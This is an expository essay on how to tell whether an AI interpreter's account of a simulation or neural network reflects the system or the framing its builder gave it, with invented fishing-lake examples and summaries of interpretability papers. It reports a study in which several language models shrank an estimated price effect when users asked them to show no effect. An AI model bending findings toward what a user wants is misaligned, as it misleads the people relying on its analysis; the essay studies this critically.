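# Telling whether an AI model's interpretation of a system reflects the system or the framing it was given

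## Models that interpret systems, and what their builders give them

Researchers use AI models to interpret systems that people cannot easily read, such as a simulation that produces a long log, an AI agent working on a task, or a neural network, whose inner workings consist of numbers. A language model receives data from the system and describes in ordinary language what the system is doing. The description may be right, or it may repeat what the model's instructions suggested or what the people who wrote them already believed. A reader cannot tell which from the text alone.

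The system under study is the *target system*, and the model that reads data from it and puts the result into words is the *interpreter*. The *builder* is the person or team that sets up the interpreter. The builder chooses which data the interpreter gets and supplies the *framing*, which is everything else the interpreter receives: the prompt (its written instructions), the names of categories, worked examples, and any hint of the expected answer. The builder, or a program the builder chose, then grades the interpretation by some *criterion*, such as whether it matches what the builder saw in a plot.

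### From a list of numbers to a sentence

When a neural network processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, between input and output. Activations carry information about what the network is computing, but *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) describes them as illegible to humans in their raw form. A *verbalizer* is an interpreter that takes activations as input and describes them in words.

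In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) applied a verbalizer to Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The researchers recorded the activation at the line break, before Opus 4.6 began the second line, and fed it to the verbalizer, a second network of the same design. A language model normally begins by turning each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers. The verbalizer's prompt contains one placeholder token, whose vector the researchers replaced with the recorded activation, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then generated text one token at a time, as any language model does.

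It produced several short snippets about comic verse, all of which mentioned a rabbit. The snippets also included lines of verse and a white jacket, neither of which was in the input. The researchers interpreted the snippets as evidence that Opus 4.6 was already representing a plan to end the couplet with "rabbit".

The verbalizer's prompt is short, but it still frames the task. It addresses the verbalizer as "a meticulous AI researcher conducting an important investigation" and requests four or five snippets on the vector's semantic content, so its writer had already assumed that the vector has such content. Training added more framing. The verbalizer learned its style of description from summaries by another Claude model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their prompt for those summaries "deliberately leads the witness". During training, they graded the descriptions using another network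 that tries to rebuild the activation from the description. They also knew where to look and which word to look for, because Lindsey and colleagues had earlier reported that another Claude model plans ahead on the same couplet. The description therefore depended on several choices people made, as well as on the activation. That doesn't make their interpretation wrong, and they went on to alter the activation to see whether the rhyme changed.

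### Activations, logs and self-reports

Older tools for reading activations choose from a fixed list of outputs. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that sorts activations into classes a researcher defined beforehand, and as Blasi Núñez and colleagues point out, it cannot express a concept outside those classes. A verbalizer can write anything, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could therefore infer more than the activation encodes and describe structure that is not there. Verbalizers also differ in how much the builder puts into the prompt. The one in the rhyme case receives the same prompt every time. Activation oracles, which *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) places in the same family, answer whatever question the builder asks about an activation, such as whether the model is aware that someone is evaluating it. Because such a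 question names what the builder is looking for, an oracle could guess a plausible answer from it, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give prompted answers less weight.

A language model can also be given the log of a finished agent-based simulation, in which a programmer writes rules for individual agents, lets them interact many times, and watches what overall pattern forms. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) mentions a classic case in which mild preferences about neighbours lead to segregation, a pattern that nobody wrote into the rules. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) lists possible uses for a language model here: finding trends and tipping points, explaining how an outcome arose, comparing runs, and rewriting the findings for policymakers or community groups. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025)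 considers this a comparatively low-risk use of language models, because the simulation still produces the numbers and the language model only puts them into words. But the log records what happened at each step, not why, so the language model has to infer the causes. The same paper warns that its account may include causes that the simulation does not contain.

A language model can also report on its own state, as when a user asks it why it gave an answer. The target system and the interpreter are then the same network. In a more controlled version, cited by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Lindsey injected vectors into a model's activations and examined whether the model could report their content. Verbalizers also come close to self-report because they can start as copies of the target, and Anthropic's public announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presents the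 core idea as training Claude to explain its own activations. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a verbalizer acquires its vocabulary of self-description in training. They worry that a regulator who has read that the method reveals a model's true thoughts may treat its output as testimony, or treat the absence of a damning sentence as exoneration. Readers can check a claim about a simulation against the simulation's code, but they have no comparable record of a model's beliefs, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede they cannot observe directly.

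### How co-design arises

Suppose that a builder wants an interpreter for the logs of her simulation. She first watches a few runs, because it is hard to write useful instructions for data she hasn't seen, and comes to think that the agents are forming alliances. The interpreter needs categories for the events in the log, so she chooses "alliance", "betrayal" and "truce", which fit her view. Its first outputs are vague or leave out what she saw, so she adds an example, tightens a definition and tries again. After a few rounds, the interpreter's output shows alliances where she had seen them, so she stops revising and writes that an AI analysis confirmed the pattern.

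Most of this is ordinary practice. *A Guide to Large Language Models in Modeling and Simulation* (Giabbanelli, 2026) describes the prompt as how users specify tasks, constraints and evaluation criteria, and cites studies in which users arrived at their prompts by trial and error. In a case from Giabbanelli's own work, his team wanted empathetic narratives about simulated agents, to explain the agents to decision-makers. A direct request for empathy produced melodrama "with a hint of 19th century romanticism", but asking for the manner of public figures known for their empathy produced something more relatable, which suited the team better. This is a sensible way to choose a prompt for style, where the readers' needs are what matters, but a poor way to settle whether agents are forming alliances, because an output can suit the builder's needs and still be false.

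The trouble lies in when the builder stops. Let *A* be the event that the interpreter's output agrees with the builder's view. By Bayes' rule, observing *A* multiplies the odds that the view is right by

P(*A* | view right) / P(*A* | view wrong).

If the builder keeps revising the prompt until *A* occurs, both probabilities move towards 1, and so does their ratio. At a ratio of exactly 1, the agreement carries no information. How close the ratio gets to 1 depends on how easily the prompt's wording can change the interpreter's output. The agreement provides very little evidence if some wording will always produce the word "alliance" whatever the data show, and more if the data can prevent that under every wording.

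One remedy, which Giabbanelli recommends, is a second prompt that checks the output of the first. This helps only if the second prompt checks that output against the data. His sample validation prompt asks the model whether a causal relationship exists between two named concepts, such as smoking and cancer, which a model can answer from general knowledge. That is reasonable for his task of mapping how concepts relate, but the same kind of check on a simulation log would pass any plausible story, including one about events that never happened in the run.

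The builder may also shape the target system. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2026), in *Too human to model*, describe a thought experiment in which 100 consumer agents, each driven by a language model, talk to one another and decide whether to adopt a new product. The modeller counts the adoptions in the text logs and plots them. The spread of an innovation typically follows an S-shaped curve. If the simulated curve rises too fast or is too flat, the modeller has no simple parameter to adjust and may have to rewrite the agents' prompts, personas or memory by trial and error. The agents' instructions may therefore contain the modeller's idea of how an innovation spreads before an interpreter reads the logs. An interpreter that reports a normal diffusion process could be right about the simulation, but its report would be weak evidence that real consumers behave that way.

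This is the *co-design problem*. When the same people shape the system, the framing and the grading, agreement among the three proves little.

### Epistemic computational objects

*A Research Agenda for Joint Epistemic Model Building*, a 2026 blog post that its author labels exploratory and "more of a hunch", aims for models to be built jointly. It introduces the *epistemic computational object* (ECO), which has three layers. Mental models are the assumptions and intuitions that experts and other interested people bring to a problem. World models simulate the domain. A language model translates between the two. One of the post's examples is marine protected areas, where conservation biologists, fishing companies and coastal communities disagree about what to protect. The simulation would cover ocean circulation, species migration, fishing fleets and patrols, and the language model would summarise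 runs and propose boundaries.

Builders develop an ECO in a loop. They collect people's assumptions through interviews, workshops or a dialogue mediated by a language model. The language model turns the assumptions into a simulation. The builders run it, look for where its output differs from what people expected, then feed the results back through the language model to revise the assumptions. *Features of Epistemic Compute Objects*, a follow-up by the same author, proposes keeping everything in a single repository that records every change to its files. The repository would hold papers, simulation code, instructions for the language model, and a set of vetted statements against which the builders test each new version. The author had not yet built an ECO under that name, so only the design can be judged.

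Suppose the people consulted believe that patrols deter illegal fishing. The language model writes that belief into the simulation as a parameter. The simulation then shows illegal fishing falling as patrols increase, and the language model, following instructions from the same repository, reports that patrols deter illegal fishing. All the layers agree because they all start from what the people consulted believed. The vetted statements may not help much. Some would come from earlier runs of the same simulation, which can reveal that a change has broken something but not that the first interpretation was mistaken. Others would come from conference proceedings, which at least lie outside the simulation.

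The design has two safeguards. Every simulation parameter should map back to a stated assumption, so a sceptic could find the belief about patrols in the code and change it in a copy of the repository. The agenda also treats departures from expectation as the most valuable product of a run, and a result that surprises the builders is less likely to be something they put there. Both safeguards apply to the simulation and its numbers. The step from numbers to prose has less protection. The agenda's research questions include whether a language model can translate faithfully between people's intentions and simulation parameters, but not whether it can summarise the output faithfully. An ECO also lacks the separation that makes log reading comparatively safe in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, because the language model that explains the simulation has also helped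 to write it.

### Twenty agents and one resource

An invented simulation, small enough to check by hand, has the same difficulty in a simpler form. Twenty agents share a lake that can hold 1,000 units of fish. In each round every agent takes a catch, and the remaining stock then grows by a quarter, up to the lake's limit. If each agent takes 10 units, the group takes 200, and the remaining 800 grow back to 1,000 every round. If each takes 12, the group takes 240 and the stock recovers only to 950. It falls to about 888 after the next round, and the decline speeds up until the stock collapses to about 8 units at the start of the ninth round. The log lists the stock and every agent's catch for each round.

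The builder gives the same interpreter the log of a stable run twice, telling it first to look for emerging cooperation and then to look for emerging conflict. The interpreter might reply to the first prompt that the agents have settled on a norm of restraint that preserves the lake, and to the second that they are in a standoff, each holding to an equal share. Both replies fit the log, which records twenty catches of 10 in every round.

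Whether either reply is true depends on the agents' rules, which the log does not contain. Each agent might take 10 units whatever the others do, in which case there is neither cooperation nor conflict. Or each agent might take 10 only if nobody took more than 10 in the previous round, and otherwise take 12, which is much closer to cooperation under threat. If everyone starts at 10, the two rules produce the same log. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* makes the general point that different rules may produce similar outcomes, so a pattern does not establish the mechanism behind it.

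A builder who expects cooperation can therefore write the first prompt, receive the first reply and take the stable stock as confirmation, whichever rule the agents follow. An interpretation *tracks* the system if it changes correctly when the system changes and the framing stays the same. A single reply cannot show this, however well it fits the log. How can anyone tell whether an interpretation reflects the target system or the framing its builder supplied?

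## What it means for an interpretation to track a system

An interpretation that tracks a system changes correctly when the builder changes the system and keeps the framing fixed. It also stays the same when she changes the framing but keeps the system and the question fixed. Together, these comparisons let her separate the system's influence on the interpretation from the framing's.

Researchers who study self-reports by language models use a similar standard. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several criteria for introspective awareness, two of which apply to any interpreter. The description must be accurate, and it must be grounded, meaning a different internal state would have led to a different description. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tests grounding by comparing ordinary runs of a model with runs in which the researchers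 altered its internal state. In the theory of testing, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden similarly hold in *The concept of validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the outcome.

The word "cause" matters here because an interpreter that responded only to the length of the log could seem to follow the fate of the lake. In the fishing example, the stock collapses within nine rounds, so a collapsing run may leave a shorter log than a stable one. To rule this out, the builder has to change the agents' catches herself and keep the number of rounds the same. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, distinguish three kinds of question: whether two things vary together, whether changing one changes the other, and whether changing one would have made a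 difference in a particular case. Each needs stronger evidence than the one before. They examined 186 claims from 50 papers on the insides of models and judged that readers could take roughly half of them to claim more than the method established. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings.

### Two interpreters at the lake

We first need a definition of "cooperation" that we can check against the log. Here, the group cooperates if it takes no more fish in a round than the lake replaces. Twenty catches of 10 count as cooperation under this definition, but twenty catches of 12 do not.

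The builder writes two prompts with the same definition and the same yes-or-no question. She adds in prompt A that she expects cooperation and in prompt B that she expects conflict. She tests two interpreters many times on stable and collapsing runs and counts how often each one reports cooperation. The figures are fictitious.

| | Prompt A, stable | Prompt A, collapsing | Prompt B, stable | Prompt B, collapsing |
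|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter 1 | 90% | 85% | 20% | 15% |
| Interpreter 2 | 90% | 10% | 86% | 6% |

The *system effect* is the difference that the state of the lake makes while the prompt stays the same. For Interpreter 1 it is 5 percentage points under either prompt. The *framing effect*, the difference that the prompt makes while the lake stays the same, is 70 points. Interpreter 2 has a system effect of 80 points and a framing effect of 4. It tracks the lake closely, though not perfectly, while Interpreter 1 mostly repeats what the builder told it to expect. (With more prompts and more systems, the same comparison becomes a division of the variance in the replies.)

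On stable runs under prompt A, both interpreters report cooperation 90% of the time. A builder with only stable runs and her own prompt could not tell which interpreter she was using.

The percentages describe an interpreter's behaviour over many runs, so they can't establish what produced any single reply. Because Interpreter 2 reports cooperation in 10% of collapsing runs, some of its correct replies about stable runs might have been the same if the stock had collapsed, but the percentages can't identify which ones.

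### How much a reply is worth

Suppose stable and collapsing runs are equally likely and the builder uses prompt A. The likelihood ratio of a reply is the rate at which the interpreter gives it in stable runs divided by the rate in collapsing runs. When Interpreter 1 reports cooperation, the ratio is 90/85, or about 1.06, which raises the probability of a stable run from 50% to 51%. When Interpreter 2 reports cooperation, the ratio is 90/10, or 9, which raises the probability to 90%.

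Mutual information measures the same contrast as an average over both possible replies. It is the amount by which learning the reply reduces uncertainty about the state of the lake. Uncertainty between two equally likely states is one bit, so a perfect interpreter would convey one bit. If *S* is the state and *R* the reply, then

I(*S*; *R*) = H(*R*) − H(*R* | *S*).

H(*R*) is the uncertainty about the reply before the state is known, and H(*R* | *S*) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. A yes-or-no reply that is "yes" with probability *p* has an uncertainty of −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). Interpreter 1 reports cooperation in 87.5% of all runs, which gives an uncertainty of 0.544 bits. The uncertainty is 0.469 bits within stable runs and 0.610 within collapsing runs, an average of 0.539. Knowing the state therefore reduces the uncertainty by about 0.004 bits. For Interpreter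 2, the reduction is 1 − 0.469, or about 0.53 bits.

If the run is stable and the builder tosses a coin to choose prompt A or B, Interpreter 1's reply gives about 0.40 bits of information about her choice, and Interpreter 2's gives about 0.003 bits. Someone who saw only Interpreter 1's replies would learn far more about the prompt than about the fish.

A ratio close to 1 was also what made agreement nearly worthless when a builder kept revising her prompt. The same can happen with a prompt that she never revises, if two premises hold:

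1. The framing contains the builder's view.
2. Under that framing, the interpreter agrees with her about as often when she is wrong as when she is right.

The builder can check whether the framing contains her view by rereading her prompt, category names and examples. But she can't infer from a hint how often the interpreter agrees when she is wrong. Interpreter 2 receives the same hint, and its agreement still multiplies the odds by 9, so agreement can still be evidence when the prompt is leading. Nobody knows how strong that evidence is until somebody has measured how the interpreter replies when the builder is wrong.

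The argument also doesn't imply that she is wrong. If she was 90% sure of cooperation for good reasons, agreement from Interpreter 1 makes her 90.5% sure, and she is probably right. But it would be a mistake to write that an AI analysis had confirmed her view, because she had nearly all of that confidence beforehand. Repeating the question would add evidence slowly. Even if the replies were independent, she would need 39 reports of cooperation in a row from Interpreter 1 to move the odds as far as one report from Interpreter 2. A reply that goes against the hint is slightly stronger evidence. When Interpreter 1 denies cooperation under prompt A, the ratio is 10/15, and the probability of a stable run falls from 50% to 40%.

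### A limit on what an interpretation can add

An interpretation can carry real information about a system and still be of no use to a reader who already had that information. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, a benchmark built from language models that the researchers trained to follow known decision rules, prove a limit on how much an extra signal can help. Their Proposition 2.1 uses five quantities:

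- *D* is a transcript of inputs to the target model and its answers.
- *V* is the explanation that the target model gives in words when someone prompts it for one.
- *W* is the output of a tool that reads the model's internals.
- *X* is a new input.
- *Y* is the model's answer to *X*, either 0 or 1.

Acc\*(*D*, *V*) is the highest accuracy that any method could reach in predicting *Y* from *D*, *V* and *X*. Acc\*(*D*, *V*, *W*) is the highest accuracy when the method also has *W*. The proposition states that

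0 ≤ Acc\*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc\*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ I(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)).

The last term, I(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*), is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much *W* reduces uncertainty about *Y* for someone who already has *D*, *V* and *X*. It is in nats because the logarithms are natural, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. If *W* supplies 0.005 nats, the tool can raise the best possible accuracy by at most √(0.005/2) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. If *W* supplies nothing new about *Y*, the gain is zero.

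The gain can't be negative, because a predictor can always ignore *W*. The best predictor picks the likelier value of *Y*, so *W* can improve its accuracy only by changing the probability that *Y* is 1, and the gain is at most the average size of that change. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits each change to the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The average of these divergences is the conditional mutual information, and the average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average, so the gain is at most the square root of half the conditional mutual information.

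The proof treats *D*, *V* and *X* as one body of prior information, so the same limit applies if that body includes the builder's framing. To apply the limit to the lake, let *W* be the reply under prompt A, let *Y* be the state of the run, and suppose that the predictor otherwise knows only that the two states are equally likely. Interpreter 1's reply gives about 0.0029 nats of information about *Y*, so the predictor can gain at most 3.8 points over a coin toss. The actual gain is 2.5 points. For Interpreter 2, the limit is 43 points and the actual gain is 40.

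A reply that conveys little information about a run can improve guesses about it only slightly, but a reply that conveys more may not improve them at all. If nine runs in ten are stable, Interpreter 2's reply under prompt A conveys about 0.21 bits about the run, yet the best guess after reading it is right 90% of the time, the same as always guessing "stable". A report of cooperation makes a stable run almost certain, but "stable" was already the best guess. A denial makes stable and unstable equally likely, so guessing "unstable" is no better than guessing "stable".

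The limit also assumes a predictor that makes perfect use of the information it has. A real reader who has overlooked something in the transcript may improve by more than the limit when an interpretation draws attention to it. Zhong and colleagues describe a similar problem, which they call the elicitation confounder. If prompting alone would reveal the target's behaviour, an apparent gain from reading its internals may only reflect better use of prompting.

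### When the answer should depend on the framing

An interpretation should sometimes change a lot when the framing changes. Suppose a third prompt defines cooperation as agents adjusting their catches to what the others take. Agents that always take 10 keep the lake full, so they cooperate under the builder's original definition, but they don't adjust to anyone, so they don't cooperate under the new one. An interpreter that answers "yes" to one prompt and "no" to the other is right both times, because the prompts ask different questions. The change is illegitimate when the data, the question and the definitions stay the same but the answer shifts towards a preference hinted at in the prompt.

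Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, make this distinction for statistical analysis. They compare a language model to a calculator, which should give different results for different sums but is broken if it answers 5 to "2+2" because the user said she needed a 5. To test models for this fault, they simulated five years of prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. In the simulated data, mergers raised prices by about 7 to 10% in three of the six departments and had no effect in the other three. Fourteen language models analysed the same data under prompts in which the user wanted to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger, to show that they do, or to show that they do not.

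The request to show no rise strongly reduced the effect estimated by Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. These models were also among the most accurate under the neutral prompt, but that accuracy did not prevent the reduction. Allen and Peterson suggest that a model that can see several defensible ways to analyse the data may also respond more to cues about which result the user wants. Their experiment establishes the pattern for models available by early 2026 but does not test that explanation.

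One could object that "show that prices did not rise" is a different task, a request for a one-sided case, and that a helpful assistant should comply. Allen and Peterson answer that the assistant could present the findings charitably, add caveats or propose further analyses without changing its conclusions. This is convincing for a number, since the simulated price effect has the same true size whatever the user plans to do with it. It is harder to apply to an interpretation in prose, where changing the emphasis can change the conclusion.

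A stated expectation is harder to classify than a stated wish. If the builder has watched hundreds of runs, her expectation is information about the lake, and an interpreter with an ambiguous log could reasonably give it some weight. Its reply might well be more accurate as a result, but she could not count that reply as independent support, because it would partly reflect her own opinion. If she wants to check her view, she should leave it out of the prompt even when she has good grounds for it.

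### Guesses, fixed answers and wrong names

Accuracy alone cannot establish tracking. If nine runs in ten are stable, an interpreter that ignores the log and always reports cooperation is right 90% of the time, as often as Interpreter 2 under prompt A, but its system effect is zero. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) rules out the same kind of luck in self-reports by requiring that a report describe an internal state accurately and that a causal process link that state to the report. The philosopher Robert Nozick similarly argued that, roughly, a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. Always guessing cooperation may still be a sensible basis for action when collapses are rare, but the guess isn't based on the particular run and will be wrong in every run that collapses.

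An interpreter that never changes its answer also has a framing effect of zero, so giving the same answer under different prompts isn't enough either. Allen and Peterson's stability measure, for example, records how far a model's estimate drops when the prompt changes from neutral to asking for no rise. A model that found no effect under either prompt would therefore count as perfectly stable. They avoid this problem by measuring accuracy separately.

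An answer that stays the same across runs can also be correct. "Twenty agents share one lake" should never change, because it is true of every run. A builder can test tracking only for properties that differ between the runs she compares, and an interpreter that tracks one property may miss another. For example, it might follow the size of the stock closely but miss that one agent has begun to take twice its share.

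Suppose a third interpreter distinguishes stable runs from collapsing ones as well as Interpreter 2 does, but swaps the labels. It reports cooperation in 10% of stable runs and 90% of collapsing ones. The mutual information is still 0.53 bits, because it doesn't depend on what the replies are called. Taken at face value, the replies are wrong nine times in ten, though a reader who knew about the swap could reverse them and be right that often. This interpreter has a large system effect but does not track the lake, because its answers change in the wrong direction.

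A wrong name can be much harder to notice when the interpreter responds to something that usually accompanies the property it names. Suppose it looks only at the stock and reports cooperation whenever the stock stays at 1,000. It would pass every test on the stable and collapsing runs described so far. Then the builder adds 50 fish at the end of each round. If every agent takes 12, the remaining 760 fish grow to 950, and the extra 50 bring the stock back to 1,000. The interpreter still reports cooperation, although the group is taking 240 fish a round and the lake replaces only 190. Joshi and colleagues warn of the same weakness in probes, since one that classifies sentiment with 95% accuracy may be relying on something correlated with sentiment. The builder will discover the error only if she tries a run in which the stock doesn't reflect how much the agents catch.

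### Descriptions that fit equally well

Two interpreters can describe the same system differently without either being wrong. One reports that the agents caught 200 fish and left 800. The other reports that the lake held 1,000 fish before the catch and 800 after it. Anyone can convert one description into the other, and a change in the catch would alter both. Joshi and colleagues give the example of Cartesian and polar coordinates, which describe the same geometric relations with different numbers.

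With neural networks, it is less obvious which differences are harmless. Researchers often use an autoencoder, a network that translates an activation into a new set of coordinates and then rebuilds the activation from them. Call the translation *r* and the rebuilding *q*, so that an activation *x* comes back as *q*(*r*(*x*)). Now take any reversible way of mixing the coordinates, *a*, and its inverse, *a*⁻¹. Apply *a*⁻¹ after the translation and *a* before the rebuilding, and the two cancel:

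*q*(*a*(*a*⁻¹(*r*(*x*)))) = *q*(*r*(*x*)).

The altered autoencoder rebuilds every activation exactly as well as the original, but its coordinates differ. In the original, one coordinate might seem to stand for speech and another for music, while in the altered version each coordinate blends the two. If the researchers grade only the rebuilding, they have no reason to prefer either version, so the label "speech" depends on which one they happened to get. Sparse autoencoders, a common type, narrow the choice by favouring solutions in which few coordinates are active at once. But Joshi and colleagues point out that several sparse solutions can score about equally well.

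They call this issue *identifiability*. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that nobody can tell apart using the available interactions with the system. A quantity is identifiable up to an equivalence class if it has the same value for every hypothesis in the class and different values for different classes. Evidence can then establish which class contains the correct hypothesis, but not which hypothesis in that class is correct.

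More varied evidence can split a class. Joshi and colleagues describe two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same until somebody brings a magnet near. The two rules for the fishing agents, "habit" and "cooperation under threat", likewise produce the same stable log, but they differ in more than wording. If one agent takes 12 in one round, habitual agents carry on at 10, while agents that cooperate under threat switch to 12. Until that happens, an interpreter that picks one of the rules must rely on something other than the log, such as the prompt or its general knowledge of how people fish.

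Researchers have found this problem in real networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several circuits (parts of a network) could each reproduce the network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations.

One pragmatic response is to accept any explanation that helps predict or control the system, without asking which one is true. Joshi and colleagues object that success on the tested cases supports a wider conclusion only if rival explanations that fail elsewhere would also fail the tests. Both positions have some merit in the lake example. The two rules predict every round of an undisturbed run equally well, so a builder who cares only about undisturbed runs can choose either. But if she chooses "habit" and plans a fishery around it, one greedy agent could set off a collapse she had no reason to expect.

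An interpreter working from the stable log alone should therefore claim only what both rules imply, which is that every agent took 10 fish in every round and the lake replaced them. If the interpreter also describes a norm of restraint, that claim came from somewhere other than the log, even if a later run confirms it.

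## What an interpreter could say without seeing the system

An interpreter could have produced some correct interpretations without any data from the system. Suppose a language model processes the words "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", and a verbalizer that reads its activations is asked about the official currency and answers "the New Zealand dollar". An ordinary chatbot would probably give the same answer from the text and the question alone, because the text names the country and most language models have learned its currency.

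*Privileged information* is information that a researcher can obtain from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, adapt the term from the philosopher W. P. Alston, for whom knowledge of an agent's state is privileged if an observer cannot see that state directly. They point out that a verbalizer can also answer without privileged information, by recovering the input text from the activations or by drawing on knowledge it retained from training.

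To check for this, a researcher can measure a *withheld-data baseline*, the score that the same interpreter, or an equally capable one, reaches without the data it is meant to interpret. If she removes the activations but leaves the text, the baseline measures how well the interpreter does from the text and its own knowledge. If she also removes the text, the interpreter has only its own knowledge and any hints in the question. The builder of the lake simulation could withhold the log from the interpreter and keep her prompt about twenty agents who share a fishery. If the interpreter still writes that the agents have settled on a norm of restraint, the same sentence written with the log is weak evidence about the run.

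### Tests that a text-only model can pass

Li and colleagues examined two verbalization methods. One is Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced and which needs no training if the verbalizer is a copy of the target. The researcher takes the activation at the last token of the text and inserts it in place of *x* in an unfinished sentence, such as "The official currency of *x*", which the verbalizer completes. The researcher repeats the insertion at each of the verbalizer's successive layers of computation. The model Llama has 32 layers, so each activation yields 32 completions, and the attempt counts as correct if any of them contains the right answer.

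Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), from Pan and colleagues, gives the verbalizer more information. The researcher first trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations, then inserts the target's activations for every token of the text, all from one layer, and asks a question. LIT produces one answer, so it has only one chance to be right.

Earlier researchers had evaluated both methods on six fact-retrieval tasks, including the currency task. Li and colleagues repeated these tests with two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama and Ministral, using each as both target and verbalizer. For the baseline, they gave the same model the text and the question but no activations. The table shows the share of correct answers for Llama. The last column is from a second experiment, in which a model answered from text that another model had rebuilt from the activations.

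| Task | Text alone | LIT | Patchscopes | Rebuilt text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Country of a food | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Maker of a product | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

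Ministral averaged 0.68 from the text alone, 0.61 with LIT and 0.27 with Patchscopes, but results varied by task. With Llama, LIT beat the text-only model on both athlete tasks and did worse on the food task, which has only 36 examples. The Patchscopes scores are unstable. When Li and colleagues ran the Llama tests one after another instead of in parallel, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.49, still well below the baseline.

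These results are a stronger criticism of the tests than of LIT. LIT named the right currency in 79% of cases without receiving the text, so it almost certainly got some information from the activations. But the tests can't show whether that information included anything that wasn't in the text. The text-only model is a copy of the target, so it can also supply any fact that the target might have added while processing the text. Li and colleagues conclude that such tests can show whether the target has discarded information about its input, but not whether it has added any.

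### Rebuilding the text from the activations

LIT could score this well by *text inversion*, recovering the input text from the activations and then answering as a chatbot would. To test whether the activations preserve enough of the text for this, Li and colleagues trained another copy of Llama to reconstruct passages from their activations. The training set contained 8.8 million passages, none from the six tasks. On the task texts, the reconstructions scored 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how closely the wording matches the original. An ordinary copy of Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructions and did as well as LIT on average.

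A single activation, which is all that Patchscopes receives, preserves much less. An inversion model reconstructed "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" as "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", keeping the structure but changing the stadium. The best inversion model for single activations reached a BLEU score of only 13. Even so, a model that answered from these reconstructions beat Patchscopes on five of the six tasks when Patchscopes was limited to one layer and one attempt. With all 32 attempts, Patchscopes did better on three.

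The experiment shows that text inversion could produce LIT's scores, but not that LIT works this way. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) adds evidence that inversion can be enough. It trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, only to rebuild texts from Llama's activations, with no signal about which information later questions would need. Qwen3-4B first scored 0.411 on questions about the activations, against 0.516 for a verbalizer that started from Llama and was trained on questions. Its score rose to about 0.61 after preference optimisation, a further training stage that favours better outputs over worse ones.

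That result also bears on whether one model can read another's activations. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral with LIT to read Llama's activations, it scored zero on currencies and, for a text about paella, gave Japan as the country of origin. They acknowledged that their training might have been inadequate. Qwen3-4B's success makes that explanation more plausible.

### Invented people

A better test needs answers that the verbalizer could not get from the text or its own training. Li and colleagues therefore created PersonaQA, a set of 72 invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They trained a target model further on about 36,000 biographies and interviews of these people. The target then processed a sentence such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and a verbalizer that had never trained on the biographies had to supply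 his country and favourites.

PersonaQA has three versions, and the researchers trained a separate target on each:

- In the plain version, the facts suit the names. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket.
- The shuffled version deals the same facts out again at random, so that he comes from France and likes skiing.
- In the fantasy version, the people and the facts are both made up. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

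The scores for country of origin were as follows.

| | Plain | Shuffled | Fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, text alone | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Llama, LIT | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Llama, Patchscopes | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Ministral, text alone | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Ministral, LIT | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Ministral, Patchscopes | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

In the plain version with Ministral, LIT, which reads the activations, named every country correctly, while the text-only model named almost none. Much of this gap comes from a weak baseline. The text-only model often refused to answer or gave chatty replies that ran past the 20-token limit, whereas LIT had been trained to answer briefly. A baseline is informative only if the interpreter without the data is otherwise as good at the task. In the shuffled version, where a name no longer suggests a country, LIT's advantage disappears.

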